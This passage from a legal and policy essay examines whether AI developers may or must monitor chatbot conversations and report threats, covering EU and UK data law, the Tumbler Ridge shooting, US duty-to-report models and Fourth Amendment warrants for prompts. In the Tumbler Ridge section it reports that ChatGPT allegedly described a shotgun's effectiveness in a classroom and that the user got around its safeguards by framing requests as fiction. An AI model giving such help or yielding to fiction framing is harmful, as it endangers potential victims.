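The European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. None of the changes to the GDPR is law yet. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, after which Parliament and the member states have to negotiate.

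The Commission's draft would have helped developers that monitor conversations. A Council of the EU discussion note describes a proposed Article 88c, on legitimate interest in the "development and operation" of AI systems, and a new exception for sensitive data. "Operation" could include checking a chatbot's traffic for misuse. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need to add a provision on legitimate interest. They are probably right about ordinary classifiers, which the existing legitimate interest test already allows. The exception for sensitive data would make more difference, because a developer's case for monitoring is weakest under Article 9.

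The member states' version appears narrower. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White describes it as allowing developers to use sensitive data to train AI models and for biometric verification, with new safeguards. If the final law went no further, a developer might find it easier to train a misuse classifier on conversations about users' health than to run the classifier on those conversations.

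The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected to two other Commission proposals. It said one would turn Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and the other would widen the definition of research and treat any reuse of data for research as compatible with the original purpose. The research proposal would have made it much easier to justify Anthropic's use of flagged chats for safety research. By March 2026, a draft from the member states had dropped both the new Article 22 and the wider definition, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

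### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since made it easier for companies to use personal data against crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime. A company that relies on one must still show that the processing is necessary, but it no longer has to balance its interest against the user's. If the man with the bomb lived in Leeds, the developer could use this basis for both the scan and the report to the police. The EU Court's objection in the Facebook case would have little force in Britain, because Parliament has declared the interest legitimate.

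Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also covers the two kinds of data that cause the most trouble in the EU. It lets companies process sensitive data and data on offences to prevent or detect unlawful acts, if asking for consent would defeat the purpose and there is a substantial public interest. The 2025 Act relaxed the rule on automated decisions. A company may now generally ban a user automatically if it tells them, lets them contest the ban and provides human review on request. Stricter conditions apply when the decision relies on sensitive data.

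A developer with users in Lyon and Leeds could run the same classifier in both places, but it would have to justify what it did with the results separately in each. Many companies will apply the stricter European limits to everyone because one system is cheaper to run. A company that does not could lawfully report a Leeds user for planning a burglary, but it would need a basis in French or EU law to report a Lyon user for the same thing.

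## The view that developers should have to detect and report danger

A developer that may lawfully report a bomb plot to the police is usually not required to do so. Supporters of a legal duty see this as the main defect of the present law. Often only the company knows what a user has written, and the intended victims cannot protect themselves from a threat they don't know about. The company also has reasons not to report. A report can bring bad publicity or a complaint from an innocent user, while silence rarely harms the company because most threats are never carried out.

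Banning a dangerous user doesn't solve the problem, because the user can move to another company's model, as de Mello Barreto points out. When each company sets its own threshold for reporting, one may only ban a user for a threat that another would report to the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

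### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were children aged 11 to 13, and 27 other people were injured. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (CP24, 2026).

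Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in California in April, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). The later complaints allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026)). British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the attack (Owen's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026)).

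The case is strong evidence for a duty to report because OpenAI's monitoring worked and the company judged the account bad enough to close. The only missing step was reporting it, which the law left to OpenAI's discretion.

It is harder to establish whether the call would have saved anyone. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so the police would have needed grounds to act in June, and the effect of their action would have had to last until February. OpenAI has asked the American court to send the survivors' and families' cases to Canada, partly because the police officers, mental-health workers and school officials who could give evidence about causation are there (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). Plaintiffs who want damages have to show that the failure to report made a difference, although a duty to report doesn't depend on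 proof that each report would succeed.

A duty to report would also not address part of the alleged failure. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and how to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction. If that is right, the model's answers were themselves dangerous, whether or not anyone called the police.

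### What Canada has done since

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Under the bill, a chatbot must immediately interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a direct response to the shooting. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences.

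Although the best-known argument for a duty to report comes from a tragedy in Canada, the country's bill does not oblige companies to call the police. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about signs that someone will kill or seriously harm another person. Companies would also have to publish safety plans that describe their policies and how often they act on them. The guidance could still matter in court, because a company that ignored it would have trouble arguing that it had acted responsibly.

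The government also says that the bill would not require services to monitor proactively for all harmful content, and Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* interprets it the same way. But a chatbot cannot interrupt someone who threatens murder unless the model or another system recognises the threat. The model might do this while composing its reply, without a separate classifier, a log or a human reviewer. The crisis rule therefore requires detection in every conversation, though perhaps not a lasting record.

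As of 5 December, the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on the bill, and it will turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. The justice minister's statement on the bill (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026) lists the constitutional protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake. Under that protection, a law authorising a search may intrude on privacy only as far as is reasonably necessary.

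British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Ottawa to go further and amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies are clearly accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also sees no need for new offences and expects C-34 to make such cases easier to argue (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026)).

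The province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence behaviour, so a ruling against OpenAI would not be a finding that it should have called the police.

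### The Florida arrest

The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home without incident and that, according to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors charged her on 30 September with what *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes as a second-degree felony. Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by early October, but its privacy policy allows disclosures that the company believes in good faith are reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm.

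Anthropic had no duty to make this report, so the case shows that voluntary referral can work quickly, but nobody can tell whether it prevented an attack. The referral saved lives if the woman would have used the gun, but if she would never have left home, it turned a diary entry into a criminal case. This doubt usually remains after a successful report, whereas a failure to report can end in a massacre that everyone can see. Public debate is therefore likely to overstate the harm of failing to report relative to the harm of mistaken reports.

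Florida's statute applies to a threat sent in a way that allows another person to view it. Prosecutors can argue that a message to Claude qualifies because Anthropic's staff read flagged chats. On that reading, the monitoring that uncovers the threat is also part of what makes sending it a crime.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The best-known model for such a duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence.

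According to Cheon and colleagues, Lior proposed in 2026 that AI companies could owe a narrow duty of this kind to protect or warn, which courts would apply case by case. The proposal is attractive because judges could consider what the company actually knew. They could treat a company that had read detailed plans for a shooting differently from one whose classifier had flagged an angry sentence.

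Comparing safety reviewers to therapists is difficult because a therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess danger and chose to take on the relationship. A reviewer may have only a few pages of text from someone they will never meet. There is also no established professional standard for what a reviewer should conclude.

*Tarasoff* might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if the county released him. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not named a victim or described an identifiable one. California's current statute on therapists' liability also requires a reasonably identifiable victim. A duty built on those rules would not cover a user who talks about shooting people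 without naming a school. Legislators who want to prevent mass shootings would have to drop the identifiable-victim requirement, which would make the duty much broader.

### Reporting child-abuse material

Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, online services in the United States must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they have actual knowledge of it. They do not have to decide whether anyone is in imminent danger. The statute expressly states that they do not have to look for the material, monitor users, or scan users' files.

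The § 2258A model is clearer than *Tarasoff*, since a company either knew of the image or did not. It works partly because the material is illegal and because software can recognise a known image from its digital fingerprint. But an apparent threat such as "I'm going to kill my brother" may be a plan, a joke or a line of dialogue, and a fingerprint cannot show which. A statute that copied § 2258A for violence would have to define what companies must report, and applying that definition would require most of the judgement that the model seemed to avoid.

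### Keeping records, as banks do

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above set amounts. Banks challenged the Act, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to De Mello Barreto, the Act was acceptable because the government could not get the records without legal process, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection with law enforcement.

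An equivalent rule for AI might require developers to keep conversations involving a few catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, for a fixed period. The police would still need to go to court to see them. The rule would help investigators after an attack, or when they already had a suspect, but it would not have alerted anyone to Van Rootselaar. It would also prevent developers from offering zero data retention for the conversations it covered.

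*Shultz* is a weaker precedent for conversations than for cheques. Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because a person's finances can reveal their associations and beliefs. Chatbot conversations can reveal these directly. De Mello Barreto therefore suggests limits that banks do not face, including automated scanning only for defined catastrophic risks, no bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, deletion after a set time, and a right for users to sue over improper access.

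### Laws that already require or assume monitoring

Some laws already require developers to look for signs of suicide or self-harm risk in conversations. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship, to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol and, from July 2027, annual reports on how many referrals the operator made. Neither law requires a police report, and California's annual reports may not contain personal information, so a legislature can require detection without requiring operators to report individual users.

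California has also considered requiring developers to report to the state. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers report AI safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires them to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. That term is aimed at failures and catastrophic misuse of the technology, so it would not normally cover one user's threat to shoot a sheriff.

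Much like § 2258A, EU law separates searching from reporting. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Article 18 requires a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly. This duty covers crimes that have already happened or are only likely, so it is wider than OpenAI's published threshold of an imminent and credible risk.

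Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they count as hosting, which means storing information that users provide, at their request. A saved chat history fits that description fairly well, since users can return to their chats and delete them. A temporary chat that the developer keeps only to check for abuse fits it poorly, because the user has asked the company not to save it. If Article 18 applies, a developer whose staff had read credible plans for a shooting in Lyon would have had to report them. The article would also supply the legal obligation that the GDPR generally requires before a company passes conversations to the police.

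The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, commits them to monitor risks after release and to make an initial report within ten days of learning that their model was involved in a death. A company can hardly know how people misuse its model without examining some real use, so following the code in effect requires some monitoring. The code does not tell companies to scan each conversation for threats, and reporting a death to the AI Office does not replace warning the police beforehand.

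### When a company becomes the state's agent

In the United States, the Constitution makes a duty to search much riskier than a duty to report. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government and ordinarily requires a warrant, but it does not bind private companies. If a developer reads a user's chat on its own initiative and finds a plan for murder, it has not violated the amendment, and the police may look at what the company's staff have already seen.

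The Fourth Amendment applies to a private company's searches when the company acts as an instrument of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and allowed tests after some other incidents. It held that the amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results. A law that ordered developers to scan every chat for threats would involve far more government pressure than the rules on optional tests did.

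In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the doctrine to online services. Yahoo and Facebook had found evidence of child exploitation in Carsten Rosenow's accounts and reported it. Rosenow argued that § 2258A had made the companies agents of the state. The court asked whether the government knew of the searches and went along with them, and whether the companies meant to help the police or serve their own ends. It found that both companies had business reasons to keep child abuse off their services. The duty to report did not make them agents of the state because they were free not to search at all. In a passage that de Mello Barreto quotes, the court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

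It also matters who receives the report. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an e-mail. AOL sent the whole e-mail to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. In an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC, although nominally a private charity, was a governmental body or at least acted as the government's agent. By opening the e-mail and the other images, the analyst had searched further than AOL did. Courts later admitted the evidence because NCMEC had acted in good faith. A developer risks the same challenge if it sends the police a user's entire history when its staff have read only one conversation.

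If Congress nevertheless required every developer to scan for planned violence and report what it found, a defendant would argue that the scan was a government search without a warrant. That argument would fail if users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they tell a chatbot. No federal court appeared to have decided that question by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). If users do have that expectation, the government would need an exception to the warrant rule.

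*Skinner* offers the best candidate, since the Court upheld the railway tests because they were meant to protect safety, not to collect evidence for prosecutions. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) the Court refused to extend that reasoning to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. The hospital ultimately wanted to get the women into treatment, but its immediate purpose was to gather evidence for threatening them with prosecution. Courts are therefore much more likely to uphold a scanning mandate that sends results to a crisis line, like New York's companion law, than one that sends them to the police.

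If a court found the mandate unlawful, a judge might exclude from evidence both the conversation and anything the police found because of it. A person who was planning an attack could then escape conviction because the law had forced the company to search the conversation, although the warning might still have stopped the attack.

### Whether a duty to report rewards not looking

If a company only has to report what it finds, it can avoid the duty by finding less. De Mello Barreto raises this objection and suggests that AI companies might find less by running models on users' own devices or by developing encryption that lets a model process text the company cannot read.

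Experience with § 2258A supports this. In 2023 Meta's services sent NCMEC more than 30 million reports, while Apple, under the same statute, sent 267. The gap reflects how much each company scans and encrypts, since Apple's customers are unlikely to commit so many fewer offenses. But Meta had no obligation to search for the material it reported, so a duty limited to reporting does not make companies stop looking.

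Developers also have reasons to monitor conversations that do not come from § 2258A. They want to keep people from stealing or attacking their models, and business customers expect safeguards. The survivors' lawsuits give developers another reason to monitor, but could also discourage it. OpenAI's critics can accuse it of a "conscious decision" only because its staff had seen the account, so a cautious lawyer might advise another company to review less.

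*Tarasoff* deals with this better than § 2258A does, because it covers what a therapist should have determined as well as what the therapist knew. A developer under a similar duty could not use its reviewers' ignorance as a defense. The threat of private lawsuits would pressure the company to search, but a court would probably be less willing to see a government order in ordinary negligence law than in a statute that required scanning. Canada's approach of making companies publish how they monitor and what they find is milder still, but it would at least expose a company that had stopped looking.

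### Whether the police would drown in false reports

Planned attacks are so rare that even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A classifier that scans conversations catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand, which leaves staff with about 100,000 users to review. If staff dismiss 99 per cent of the harmless users and report all nine dangerous ones, the police receive about 1,009 reports, only nine of which concern a real plan.

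A legal duty would worsen the ratio of false reports to real ones if it punished developers for failing to report but not for reporting mistakenly. Reviewers who feared a fine would dismiss fewer cases. If they dismissed 90 per cent of the harmless users instead of 99, the police would receive about 10,000 reports for the same nine attackers. Banks already file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, many of them mainly to protect themselves. The child-abuse reporting system has a similar problem. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023, and research that Cheon and colleagues cite found that many reports were of poor quality and the police were overloaded.

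The comparison with child-abuse reports is a decisive objection to a duty to report every angry or illegal remark. It is weaker against a duty limited to credible threats of serious violence that a person has reviewed. A thousand reports, or even ten thousand, would not overwhelm the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, and preventing nine attacks would justify many wasted visits. The remaining objection is mainly about the effect on the people reported.

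A false report can bring armed police to a user's door. Cheon and colleagues cite a warning that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with the police or needless hospital stays. A statute could reduce such visits by penalising only companies that knew of a credible threat and deliberately kept silent, and by protecting those whose reviewers considered the conversation in good faith and decided not to call the police.

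## The view that conversations should be confidential

Some privacy advocates want the law to treat a conversation with a chatbot like a letter or a talk with a counsellor, and want developers to store as little of it as possible. They argue that keeping logs to catch dangerous users puts even users who pass every safety check at risk, because police, prosecutors and people suing the company can all demand the logs for reasons unrelated to safety.

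People ask chatbots questions such as "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship," according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Someone who expects a stranger to read such a question may not ask it, and then goes without the answer even if nobody reads the log. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes four ways a stored conversation can get out: the company refers it to the police, the state forces the company to hand it over, a party to a lawsuit obtains it, or someone steals it. All four require the company to have kept the text.

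### The *New York Times* litigation

The best-known disclosure of chats arose from a civil copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted to examine what ChatGPT had written for its users. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production*, 2026). The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of conversations that people expected to be deleted.

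In June, District Judge Sidney Stein left in place the order requiring OpenAI to preserve user data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. A few days before the ruling, Noble (2025) had argued in EFF's *Copyright Cases Should Not Threaten Chatbot Users' Privacy* that users deserve a right to delete their data, a right that 19 US states and the EU already protect. The court later narrowed the order, but the plaintiffs could still seek the data OpenAI had already preserved.

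The plaintiffs also asked for the conversations themselves, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. She rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and hand over only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. The sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

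The 20 million conversations are good evidence that people will demand access to stored chats, but weaker evidence against safety logging. Many of them were probably in ordinary chat histories, which users keep so they can return to them. A developer that got rid of its misuse logs would still have those histories. The preservation order supports the privacy advocates more directly, since it applied to text that users had tried to delete. It also means that a company can keep a promise to delete chats after 30 days only if no court orders it to preserve them during that time.

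### Warrants for prompts

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data came from a child-exploitation investigation. An undercover agent was chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites, who described some exchanges with ChatGPT, including one in which he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators knew only his online username. In September 2025 they obtained a warrant that identified him by that prompt and ChatGPT's responses, and required OpenAI to disclose his name, IP addresses and other account details.

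Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited because hardly anyone else could have entered the same prompt and received the same long answers. She worries more about the warrants that may follow. If OpenAI can find one account from an unusual prompt, it can presumably find every account that entered a common one. She calls a demand for all those accounts a "reverse prompt warrant" because the police start with the words and use them to find suspects.

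Other warrants have sought the records of a person investigators had already identified. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn) describes one that the FBI served on xAI for a suspect's prompts to its chatbot, Grok. In *United States v. Kim*, Kim, who was charged with securities fraud, objected to a warrant for his ChatGPT records because they would reveal his communications with his lawyers. Inner City Press (2026) reports that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until the court had ruled on his objection. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that the judge then refused to cancel the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later.

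### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data. Content requests are for prompts and answers, while non-content requests are for information such as a name or payment details. The OpenAI figures come from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and late 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page for 2026. As of July, the latest report on Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) covered the second half of 2025.

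| Developer and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts.

The risk to any one user is very small. In the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million users, OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to content requests. But total requests to OpenAI rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months, and Google's experience suggests they could rise much further. Google received its first geofence warrant, which demands data on every phone near a crime scene, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The developers' figures also cover only government requests,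 so they exclude the 20 million conversations in the copyright case.

### The third-party doctrine

Whether the Fourth Amendment protects chats from the police depends mainly on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the telephone numbers a person dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If the doctrine covered the prompts users give to a chatbot's developer, the Constitution would let the police demand them without a warrant.

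Two later cases limit the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in e-mails stored by a commercial provider, so the government needs a warrant for their contents. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of records showing which cell towers a phone had used. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than bank slips do, and that phone owners do not really "share" their location, because a phone is practically a necessity.

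The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, ruling 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that obtaining a man's phone location data from Google was a search, even though the data covered only two hours. After a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019, police used a geofence warrant to make Google search its users' location histories. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 phones near the building, and eventually three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government had argued that Chatrie shared the data by choosing to turn on Google's Location History.

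In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan compared location history to e-mails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. She also wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Typing a question into ChatGPT is now one of those ordinary things, and the question usually reveals more about a person's thoughts than a location does.

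But the Court did not decide a case about chats, and chatbots differ from e-mail. An e-mail company carries a message to someone else, whereas a chatbot user writes to the developer's own system. This gives the developer a good claim to the party exception under the Wiretap Act. A prosecutor could use the same fact against the user, since someone who sends a letter takes the risk that the recipient will show it to the police. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as depending partly on whether the user wanted the company to have the data for its own use or only to store it. A chatbot user wants the developer's software to use the text, but only to produce an answer.

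The user probably has the better argument. The Court protected location data even though Google, too, used that data to improve its own apps. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would ask whether the police had searched a person's "papers or effects", and a typed conversation is more like a paper than a list of phone locations is.

However, misuse monitoring could weaken the user's claim to privacy. The *Warshak* court suggested that customers might lose their expectation of privacy if a provider told them it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their e-mails, which is close to what developers now tell chatbot users. *Chatrie* makes that argument harder to make but does not rule it out. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel where lawyers also warned that a court might find that users have less privacy when a chatbot passes text to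 outside plug-ins or through several AI agents.

For now, company policies provide some of the protection missing from the law. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives law enforcement the content of chats, except in emergencies. xAI's policy is looser and mentions a subpoena as one possible form of legal process. Police can often issue a subpoena without showing a judge probable cause.

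### Searching everyone's prompts

In *Chatrie*, the Court held that a geofence demand is a search but left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. Lower courts have disagreed about such searches. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", the kind of open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in Google searches under the state constitution. It also said judges must examine a warrant for search terms with special care because searching involves free expression.

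Suppose a pipe bomb explodes in Denver and the police want the name of everyone in Colorado who asked ChatGPT about pipe bombs in the previous month. Perhaps 3,000 people did, including novelists, students and worried parents. If the police needed probable cause against each of them, the warrant would fail. Laperruque and Ringrose describe a looser standard, raised by Justice Brett Kavanaugh at the hearing in *Chatrie*, that would require probable cause that everyone in the group could provide evidence as a suspect or witness. People near a bank robbery may have seen it, but asking a chatbot about bombs doesn't make someone a witness to an explosion. A prompt warrant could therefore be harder to justify than a geofence warrant, unless the prompt was as distinctive as the one about Sherlock Holmes.

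Safety records could make these searches much easier. If a developer scores conversations for signs of weapons-making, the police could ask for every account with a high score that month instead of guessing the bomber's exact words. Anthropic may keep the scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years. Such searches are a more serious objection to misuse monitoring than the copyright case, because the scores would not exist without the monitoring.

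A ruling that a search was illegal may also come too late to help the user. Courts can admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a defective warrant, and UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects Chatrie himself to lose because of that exception. Users have more dependable protection when a company has no records to hand over. Google moved location histories onto users' own devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. CyberInsider reports that Proton VPN, which hides users' internet addresses, refused all 47 legally binding requests it received in the first half of 2026 because it had no logs to search.

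### An "AI privilege"

A legal privilege keeps certain conversations, such as those between lawyer and client, out of evidence. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for stronger protection for conversations with AI, because people use chatbots for the kinds of problems they take to therapists and lawyers. Altman also has a commercial reason to want this protection, since a privilege covering OpenAI's logs might have kept the 20 million conversations from the company's opponents in court.

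Courts have not recognised such a privilege. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to prepare for talks with his lawyers. He entered information he had learned from the lawyers and later gave them the results. FBI agents searching his home found 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them. As O'Melveny explains, he held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because the conversations were not confidential. The work-product doctrine, which protects preparation for a lawsuit, did not apply either, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction.

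*Heppner* supports the case for a privilege, but has little bearing on developers' logs. The agents found the documents at Heppner's home, so he would have been no better off if Anthropic had stored nothing. In many civil cases, too, an opponent can demand the chat history directly from the user. TechSpot describes a Michigan salesman who asked ChatGPT whether anyone could recover deleted e-mails, including by subpoena. His former employer used the messages to argue that he had tried to hide evidence.

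The law also protects preparation for a lawsuit unevenly. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge protected prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, except those they relied on in their complaint. A person who cannot afford a lawyer and asks a chatbot for help may get less protection for the same work. Christakis notes that the ruling in *Warner* conflicts with *Heppner*, so this point remains unsettled.

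A privilege modelled on existing ones would not prevent misuse monitoring. Therapists hear everything their patients tell them, and the privilege restricts only what others may learn. Clients also lose attorney-client privilege if they consult a lawyer to commit a crime, and *Tarasoff* requires therapists to act on some threats. Treating conversations like letters would restrict developers much more, because postal workers may not open sealed letters to check them for threats. Advocates who use both comparisons are therefore asking for limits on sharing conversations and also for a separate, stricter rule that would stop the developer's staff from reading them at all.

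EFF wants state and federal privacy laws that limit how much data AI companies collect, keep and disclose. Laperruque and Ringrose urge Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill meant to stop agencies from avoiding warrants by buying data from brokers. It would block one way for agencies to get people's data, but would not limit what a developer stores.

### Scanning without storage

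Someone who objects mainly to logs can still accept many safety measures, such as a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb or a classifier that stops an answer and then discards the text. A developer could also scan every message and still do what EFF asks of companies, which is to minimise the data that police can reach, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish how many demands they receive.

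Meta has gone further with a WhatsApp mode, launched on 13 May 2026, that processes chats with its AI inside hardware the company cannot see into. Christakis welcomes the design but acknowledges that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation. Under such a system, OpenAI's staff could not have reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, and Anthropic's could not have reported the woman in Florida.

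Developers also reply that some misuse is visible only over time. A person might spread questions about a bomb over 40 chats and three weeks, so that each chat looks like chemistry homework. Others might divide the questions among several accounts. A classifier that checks each conversation separately would miss both. But Anthropic, which gave a similar reason for withdrawing zero data retention in June 2026, restored it for eligible customers three months later. This suggests that it found the risk manageable without keeping everyone's records.

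Storing conversations can also help users whom monitoring harms. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Some of those bans may not have depended on what the user wrote. When a ban does depend on a conversation, deleting the flagged text immediately would protect the user from the police and litigants, but it would also destroy the best evidence that the ban was a mistake.

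## What kind of service an AI developer provides, and what it may disclose

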